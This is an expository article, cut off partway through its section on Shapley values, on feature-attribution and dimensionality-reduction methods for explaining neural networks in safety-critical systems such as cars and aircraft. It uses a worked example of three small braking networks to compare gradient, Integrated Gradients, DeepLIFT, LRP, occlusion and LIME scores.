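# Feature relevance and dimensionality reduction as explanations of neural networks in safety-critical systems

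## The questions an explanation has to answer in a safety-critical system

Feature relevance estimation and dimensionality reduction are two families of techniques for explaining how trained neural networks behave. Relevance methods score each part of the input, such as each pixel of a camera image, by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. Reduction methods compress the hundreds or thousands of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output into a few that a person can plot and inspect. Engineers apply both to networks in cars, aircraft and medicine, and researchers have also applied them to large language models.

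In *Network Analysis for Explanation*, Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017) made an early argument that good performance is not enough for safety-critical systems such as automated driving, and that developers also have to assure qualities such as explainability. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly counts unintended behaviour and the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges of machine learning in aviation.

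### What a network computes

In the general form used in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a neural network is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, f(x). Each number in the list is an input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or the reading of a sensor; in a language model, the features are word tokens. If the network classifies its inputs, f(x) is the score for the class in question, such as "pedestrian".

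A neural network has layers of units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without the bend at zero, any stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

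These vectors are long. Kuwajima and Tanaka used CaffeNet, an image classifier whose last convolutional layer produces 256 grids of 13 by 13 activations, or 43,264 numbers per image. They kept only the largest activation in each grid, which still left a vector of 256 numbers.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, explain that machine learning derives its rules from training data, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software as code. An engineer who wants to know why a machine learning system did something therefore cannot look up the responsible line of code.

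### Hazards, operating conditions and shortcuts

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls a system safety-critical if its failure can harm people or the environment, or cause substantial economic loss. A hazard is a condition that can lead to such harm, such as a car driving towards a person on the road without slowing down. A neural network can cause harm only through the system that uses its output. In the paper's scheme, sensors capture the surroundings, perception components turn the data into objects, planning components choose an action, and low-level controllers carry it out. A pedestrian detector is a perception component, so its errors matter because of how the planner acts on them. Engineers therefore start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work back to what each learned component has to get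 right.

A hazard can arise even when nothing has broken. Tambon and colleagues point out that a learned component may do exactly what its makers trained it to do and still not behave as they intended.

Claims about safety hold only for stated operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) splits these conditions into parameters with permitted ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and relations among the parameters. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The ranges are often easy to state, but the relations can be almost impossible to write down in advance, especially when they involve weather, so the description usually stays incomplete.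 Operational design domains were first used for cars, but *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes them for AI systems in general, on the grounds that most audits of algorithms examine general properties and leave out where the system will run.

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the network's training data, and the range of that data rarely matches the range of operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the network may never have learned it because it appears in only a handful of training images. Inputs can also drift after deployment, for example when a vision model trained only on daylight images is used at night, or when a loose mounting makes the camera shake. These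 changes alter the mix of scenes that reaches the network without changing the right answer for any given scene.

Shortcuts make the problem harder to see. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes several cases. One network recognised cows well, but not when they were pictured away from grass. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had identified the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

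Their toy experiment shows why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer followed the pattern, because it had classified by location. At least three rules solve the original task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) and judging by location. Testing on images from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, however many images are used.

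### Three braking networks

The same problem appears in an example small enough to work out by hand. A car has a radar and a camera, whose readings r and c each range from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the sensor detects an obstacle ahead. A small network turns r and c into a braking score from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking).

The either-sensor network computes min(1, r + c) by subtracting the activation of one unit, ReLU(1 − r − c), from 1. With r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the activation and the score are both 0.5. With both readings at 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so the activation is 0 and the score is 1. The average network computes (r + c)/2 and needs no ReLU. The both-sensors network computes min(r, c) as r − ReLU(r − c).

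| Network | Formula | Both sensors at 1 | Both sensors at 0 | One at 1, the other at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-sensor | min(1, r + c) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | (r + c)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both-sensors | min(r, c) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that every test recording shows either an empty road, where both sensors read 0, or a plain obstacle, where both read 1. All three networks pass without an error. Recordings in which both sensors read the same middle value t would distinguish the either-sensor network, which scores min(1, 2t), from the other two, which both score t. Only recordings in which the sensors disagree can distinguish all three. If mud covers the lens and c drops to 0 while the radar still reads 1, the car brakes fully, by half or not at all, depending on which network it uses.

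Any car's lenses can get muddy in normal use, so a test set without muddy lenses is incomplete. None of the three networks is correct in every situation. The either-sensor network copes with the mud, but it also brakes hard on an empty road when the radar picks up a false echo, which the both-sensors network would ignore. Whether needless braking is worse than failing to brake depends on the traffic behind and on what else in the car can brake.

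### Three questions

Safety work puts three questions to an explanation of a network:

- What did the network use on this input?
- How does it organise inputs in general?
- What will it do on inputs that nobody has tried?

An investigator explaining a single braking event wants to know what the network used, and feature relevance estimation addresses that. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define it as computing a relevance score for each variable a model handles, to quantify how strongly the variable affects the output. They add that this can be thought of as an indirect way of explaining a model. Methods that compute these scores, called attribution methods, give each feature of an input one score. When the features are pixels, researchers draw the scores over the image as a heatmap.

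Explanations of this kind are local, meaning that they explain a specific input and its output. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes them from global explanations, which describe how the whole model works. Local explanations are useful for studying odd cases and debugging data, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) states that they may not carry over to the model's behaviour as a whole. It also treats relevance scores as a first step towards understanding a model's reasoning.

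How a network organises inputs in general is a global question. For the braking networks, the answer can be drawn by hand. All possible pairs of readings form a square. The either-sensor network divides it along the line r + c = 1, beyond which the score stays at 1, and the both-sensors network divides it along the diagonal r = c. Nobody can draw the corresponding picture for 256 activations. Dimensionality reduction replaces the many numbers for each input with a few while keeping a chosen property, such as how much the data vary or which inputs are neighbours. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that many methods for visualising a model's behaviour depend on it.

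Offert (2017) observes in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that spaces of very many dimensions have no counterpart in physical experience and that distances in them tend to lose their meaning. A picture in two or three dimensions is therefore already a mathematical interpretation of the network's internal state, before anyone looks at it. The picture also covers only the inputs used to make it. If the two sensors agreed in all of a thousand recorded scenes, a plot of those scenes does not include the case of the muddy lens.

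Much of the danger lies in inputs nobody has tried. With two sensors, one can put r = 1 and c = 0 into the formula and read off the answer, but a camera image has too many pixels to try every combination. Sarpong and Commey warn against using relevance scores in place of the missing tests, for example by inferring from the camera's high score that losing the camera would change the decision. How a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature is a causal question. In their account, most attribution methods measure an association relative to a chosen reference, which becomes a causal effect only under assumptions that few users state or satisfy.

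### Faithful and plausible explanations

An answer to any of the three questions can sound right but be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. Much of the literature had conflated the two. For the either-sensor network with both readings at 1, "the car braked because both sensors registered an obstacle" is plausible but misleading, since one sensor would have been enough. An engineer who believed it might add a safeguard against the wrong fault.

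Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case there. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies of language models in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong, which can make errors harder to catch. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer, and someone looking for the cause of a failure needs that accurate account of how the model reached it.

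People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by people who use an explanation do not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

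A test of faithfulness has to rely on something other than human approval. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of themselves, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. One can then compare the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. This standard makes faithfulness depend on how the model behaves on untried inputs, but only those close to an input already explained. Researchers also use other tests, which rest on differing assumptions because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

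Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to measure instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A developer might then find that a method is faithful enough for clear daytime scenes but have no grounds for relying on it at night.

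## Relevance scores from gradients and backward propagation

One large family of attribution methods scores input features using backward passes through the network. A backward pass starts at the output and applies a local rule at each unit, layer by layer, until every input feature has a relevance score. Training already uses backward passes to compute gradients, so standard software runs them efficiently, and a single pass can score every pixel of an image. The methods differ in the local rule and in the number of passes.

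### The gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast f(x) changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Computing it for one input takes one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of the units along each path from the output to a feature, then adds up the products. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs.

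In the either-sensor network, 1 − ReLU(1 − r − c), the gradient is 1 for both sensors at r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, where the ReLU's input is positive. At r = c = 1 that input is negative, so the gradient is 0 for both, although the car is braking fully. The output has saturated, meaning that small changes in the readings no longer affect it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a network that behaves the same way. The zeros correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't help an investigator who wants to know why the car braked at all.

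Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value and takes about as much computation as the gradient alone. In a purely linear model, this gives each feature's exact share of the weighted sum. For the either-sensor network at (0.3, 0.2), the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the output. At (1, 1), both scores are still 0, and the whole output comes from the constant 1 in the formula, which is called a bias term.

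Bias terms can also inflate scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit ReLU(x − 10). Gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0 just below x = 10. Just above, at x = 10 + ε, the unit outputs only ε, but the method assigns 10 + ε to the feature and −10 to the bias term. In their experiments on simulated DNA sequences, such jumps overstated the importance of weak matches to a pattern.

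### SmoothGrad

The gradient of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between almost identical inputs, which makes heatmaps grainy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradients of n noisy copies of the input, which requires n forward and n backward passes. The noise is Gaussian, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives its usual standard deviation as 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. The same averaging can be applied to other gradient methods, and *SmoothGrad* reports that it makes their maps more visually coherent, though this is not evidence that the maps are faithful to the network.

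Averaging gradients over noisy copies does little to fix saturation. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 around (1, 1), only about one copy in 5,000 falls in the region r + c < 1, where the either-sensor network has a nonzero gradient, so the average gradient is about 0.0002. Three quarters of the copies also contain at least one reading above 1, which neither sensor can produce. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise and, in one experiment, attributes as much as 12.62% of the map to them.

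### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, the reference input that stands for the features being absent. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and computes, for each feature,

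IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

For the either-sensor network with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the point at position α has r = c = α. Both slopes are 1 until r + c reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. Each sensor's average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 1 gives a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, that the relevance scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, is called completeness.

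Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the correct total and adding points if they don't. With 20 points in the braking example, nine have slope 1, ten have slope 0 and one lands exactly on the bend. If the software uses slope 0 there, each sensor scores 0.45, and the check detects the error because the total is 0.9 instead of 1.

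The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a defect in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from images of the retina. The scores were concentrated on lesions, negative inside them and positive around their edges, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries.

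The both-sensors network causes a different difficulty, because its scores depend on how it is implemented. It computes min(r, c) as r − ReLU(r − c), and the two readings are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The ReLU's input is therefore always 0, where its slope is undefined, and software has to use some value s between 0 and 1. The slope is then 1 − s for the radar and s for the camera, and these are also their scores. With s = 0 the radar gets the whole score, with s = 1 the camera does, and with s = 0.5 they share it equally. Completeness holds in every case. Writing the same minimum as c − ReLU(c − r) would swap the two sensors' scores.

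Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define path methods only where the slopes exist almost everywhere along the path, so strictly speaking these scores are undefined on the diagonal. They are defined on either side of it, but they jump from one side to the other. At (1, 0.99) the camera gets 0.99 and the radar 0, while at (0.99, 1) the camera gets 0 and the radar 0.99. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, in networks with ReLU or maximum units, a small change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the scores. Their guarantee against this covers only functions whose gradient changes smoothly.

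### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, called the reference, but takes one large step instead of using many points along the path. Forward passes on the input and the reference give every unit's activation and reference activation. A single backward pass then distributes the difference in output over the differences in input. At each unit, it uses a multiplier instead of the local slope. The multiplier is the contribution divided by the change in the unit's input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do.

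For a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. In the either-sensor network, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. Each sensor enters the unit with weight −1, and the network subtracts the unit's output, so the two minus signs cancel and each sensor scores 0.5.

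The Rescale rule handles minimums poorly. For the both-sensors network, it assigns the whole score to the smaller reading, as Integrated Gradients does, and when the readings are equal it has to use the slope at the kink. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. At (1, 1), the radar raises the ReLU's input by 1 and the camera lowers it by 1. RevealCancel averages the effect of each change with and without the other change already made. The average effect on the unit is 0.5 for the radar and −0.5 for the camera, and each sensor receives 0.5 of the braking score.

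The difference showed up in their DNA simulation, where one task was to recognise sequences that contained both of two patterns, which resembles the both-sensors network. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation is uncommon in that kind of network. The inventors ran these comparisons themselves, on small networks.

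DeepLIFT pays for its speed by depending on how a programmer builds the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance here.

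### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and hands it down from layer to layer. It takes one forward and one backward pass and returns a score for every input feature and every unit on the way. Under its basic rule, LRP-0, a unit k with relevance Rₖ distributes it over the units j below it in proportion to what each contributed:

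Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. The shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes this conservation as the defining idea of the method.

Suppose that a unit has relevance 1 and that its two inputs contribute 3 and −2. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their sum, which is 1, so the scores are 3 and −2. If the contributions nearly cancelled, the denominator would be close to zero and the scores would become very large. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.25, the scores become 2.4 and −1.6, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1 because the constant absorbs the rest. The gamma rule strengthens positive weights by replacing w with w + γ·max(0, w). With γ = 1, the contributions count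 as 6 and −2, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which still sum to 1 but are less extreme than those from LRP-0.

The inputs receive all of the conserved relevance only if no other term receives any. When the denominator includes a unit's bias term, some relevance is assigned to the bias and never reaches the features. In the either-sensor network at (1, 1), the ReLU outputs 0 and the constant 1 makes up the entire score, so both sensors get 0 relevance. Gradient times input gives the same result because the two methods are closely related. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original LRP rules match gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from the adjustments for numerical stability. Sarpong and Commey list the same equivalence for the epsilon rule in ReLU networks without bias terms. The equivalence does not hold for the gamma rule.

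Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, express several of these methods in a common form. At an internal layer, LRP, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all score a unit by multiplying its activation by a measure of how the model responds to that activation, and they differ only in that measure.

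### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the grids of activations from one layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that this layer is usually chosen because it is expected to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and position in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids position by position and sets negative totals to 0. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass that can stop at the chosen layer.

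In CaffeNet, the image classifier described earlier, Grad-CAM turns 256 grids of 13 by 13 into a single map of 169 cells. Enlarging the map to the size of the image adds no detail, so a distant pedestrian may share a cell with the kerb. The map also leaves out evidence against the class, and its values need not sum to the output. A variant multiplies the map by pixel-level scores from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the result can therefore miss inputs that count against the class. Grad-CAM does not apply to the braking networks, which have no convolutional layer.

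### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, and the LRP rules above do not cover all of their operations. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens, and the network also computes the weights from the tokens. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a rule for fixed weights does not determine how to split relevance between them. Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector by its own spread, raise the same problem.

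An older solution for such products, developed for recurrent networks, passes all the relevance to the values and none to the quantity that controls how much of them passes through. For activation functions, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives an identity rule, which passes relevance through unchanged. According to the paper, early LRP implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the other main blocks.

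A later variant, AttnLRP, has its own rules for attention and normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as gradient times input with modified slopes at those layers, so it still needs only one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass, so it doesn't need rules written for each architecture. It first goes through the graph to attach the information LRP needs, then propagates relevance backwards operation by operation.

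### Relevance inside the network

The same calculations can score internal units. Lundstrom and colleagues compute the integrated gradient through each unit, for either the whole image or one region of it. Using a picture of two traffic lights, they ranked the units in one convolutional layer by their contribution to the scores around the right-hand light and switched off the top 1%. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the relevance shifted to the left-hand light. When they ranked the units by their contribution to the whole image instead, switching off the top 1% lowered confidence to 0.939 and scattered the scores. This is only one picture, but it shows that a network can keep its answer while relying on a different part of the image.

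Scores for single units do not show which units work together. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) assigns relevance to walks, which are routes through the network that visit one unit per layer. The relevance of a walk is the output unit's share of the relevance multiplied by the share passed down at each step. The shares at each step add up to 1, and so do the relevances of all the walks. The relevance of any set of units is the sum of the relevances of the walks that pass through it. Relevances combine like probabilities, except that they can be negative. Ordinary LRP computes the total relevance of all walks between one input feature and one output, and other versions of LRP include only the walks that also pass through a given internal unit.

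Xiong and colleagues tested the measure against a direct intervention. For two sets of units, they took the network's output, subtracted the output with each set removed in turn, and added back the output with both removed. In a small digit classifier, the correlation between this quantity and their measure was 0.95 for units in two layers, against 0.46 for summed LRP scores. In VGG16, a larger image classifier, their measure's correlation was 0.53 for pairs of channels, and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.05. When they grouped activations into clusters, the lead was smaller, at 0.40 against 0.34 for removing the units. A large lead is not surprising, because the alternatives add up scores for units or measure the effect of removing them, and none was designed to isolate interactions.

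An experiment with a recurrent network showed why the shares have to add up to 1. The input had 100 time steps, and only step 80 determined the label. Normalised scores peaked at step 80, while unnormalised scores exploded at the earliest steps. Xiong and colleagues say the framework extends to any architecture, but they did not test it on transformers. The framework also requires the contributions to every unit to sum to a positive number. The either-sensor network violates this condition at (1, 1), because both sensors enter its ReLU with weight −1.

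### What completeness leaves open

The table gives the radar's and the camera's scores at (1, 1), in that order. The baseline is (0, 0) where a method needs one, and s is the slope the software uses for a ReLU at zero.

| Method | Either-sensor | Average | Both-sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without the input factor | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 − s, s |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | about 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | about 0.5, 0.5 |
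| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 − s, s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 − s, s |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-0, bias terms included | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Integrated Gradients and both versions of DeepLIFT satisfy completeness for all three networks, since every pair of their scores adds up to 1. Completeness doesn't determine how that sum is divided between the two scores, so 0.9 and 0.1, or 5 and −4, would also satisfy it.

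In Integrated Gradients, the path determines how the score is divided among the inputs. If the path raises the radar reading first and the camera reading second, the radar gets the whole score in the either-sensor network and the camera gets it in the both-sensors network. Raising the camera reading first reverses both results. Averaging over all such orders gives the Shapley value, which is 0.5 for each sensor in both networks. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to x₁, the reading that limits the result, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues make this comparison and call the preference for one method over the other somewhat subjective.

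They nevertheless hoped that further requirements would settle the choice. They argued that only path methods satisfy completeness together with three other properties, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for neural networks. They restored a version of the claim by adding the requirement that no feature may have a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Even this version allows averages over many paths, including the average that gives the Shapley value.

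### Choosing the baseline

The scores explain the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word. The baseline should contain no signal because someone can alter an image imperceptibly until its score for a class drops to zero. If that image is used as the baseline, traces of the alteration may appear in the explanation.

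With a black image as the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients gives those pixels no relevance, whatever the network does with them. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a picture of a blackbird as an example, and black clothing in a pedestrian detector's image would be affected in the same way. One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline. Another is to average over many training images as baselines, which also avoids artificial inputs unlike anything in the data. The averaged scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the same averaging for DeepLIFT, and calls the reference input DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for non-linear units.

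For a safety question, a specific fault may be the useful baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by deciding what to measure differences against. With the baseline (1, 0), which represents a muddy lens, the camera's Integrated Gradients score at (1, 1) is 0 in the either-sensor network, 0.5 in the average network and 1 in the both-sensors network. The radar scores 0 in all three because its reading does not change. The camera therefore receives the whole change in output, and the scores now distinguish the networks. Each camera score is the difference between two outputs, so anyone who thought to test a muddy lens could get it from two forward passes.

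## Relevance scores from removing inputs

Removal methods replace some of the input features and run the network again to see how the output changes. Each run is called a forward pass, or query. These methods use only the outputs, so they work even when the engineer cannot see the network's weights. They need many more queries than methods that use a backward pass, and their scores depend on the replacement values.

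### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs to test whether an image classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest grid of activations in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong activation inside the network does not prove that the decision depends on it.

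The method needs one query for the original image and one for each position of the square. Centring the square on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,177 queries, and moving it in steps of 8 pixels takes 785. Repeating the procedure gives the same map, so there is no sampling error.

The map depends on the size of the square and what fills it. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some regions raised the class score, possibly because they contained evidence for a competing class. The square can also act as a new object in the picture. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that a grey square in the background of a handwritten digit might look like a 0 or part of an 8. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural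 Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixel values instead.

When occlusion sets either sensor's reading to 0 in the braking networks at (1, 1), the output falls by 0 in the either-sensor network, 0.5 in the average network and 1 in the both-sensors network. The drops for the two sensors add up to 0, 1 and 2 respectively, but in all three networks the output at (1, 1) is 1 higher than at (0, 0). Occlusion therefore satisfies completeness only for the average network.

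Some software rescales the map so that its values sum to 1, as the algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) does. This would erase the difference between the average and both-sensors networks, since drops of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5). For the either-sensor network, it would divide zero by zero.

### LIME

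Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many features at once and fit a simple model to the results. Their method, LIME, first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then works as follows:

1. Draw N random combinations of pieces to keep, and delete or grey out the others.
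2. Query the network on each of the N altered inputs.
3. Give each result the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the altered input's distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses.
4. Select at most K pieces and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares.

The fitted model, called a surrogate, has one coefficient for each selected piece, which is that piece's relevance score. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier (not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a shortcut that its test accuracy did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

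With N = 5,000, explaining a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop. For Inception, a large image network, each explanation took around 10 minutes. An image with 50 patches has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so 5,000 queries cover almost none of them, and a second random draw gives somewhat different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, but a small σ leaves only a few samples with much influence on the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines LIME's reliability and warns against overlooking the uncertainty in its fits.

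The choice of σ matters even without sampling error. Suppose LIME queries a braking network once on each combination of sensors, with missing sensors set to 0, and fits a linear model with a constant term. Let D² be the number of missing sensors. With σ = 1, each sensor's coefficient is 0.27 for the either-sensor network, 0.5 for the average network and 0.73 for the both-sensors network. The coefficients approach the occlusion drops of 0, 0.5 and 1 as σ shrinks, and all approach 0.5 as it grows. Two engineers using LIME with different values of σ could therefore reach different conclusions about the camera for the same braking event.

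Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user.

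### Shapley values

A feature's effect on the output can depend on which other features are already present. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. It needs a value function v(S), the rule that says what the output is when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

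φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only formula with four properties:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output with all features present minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
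- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, so are its scores.

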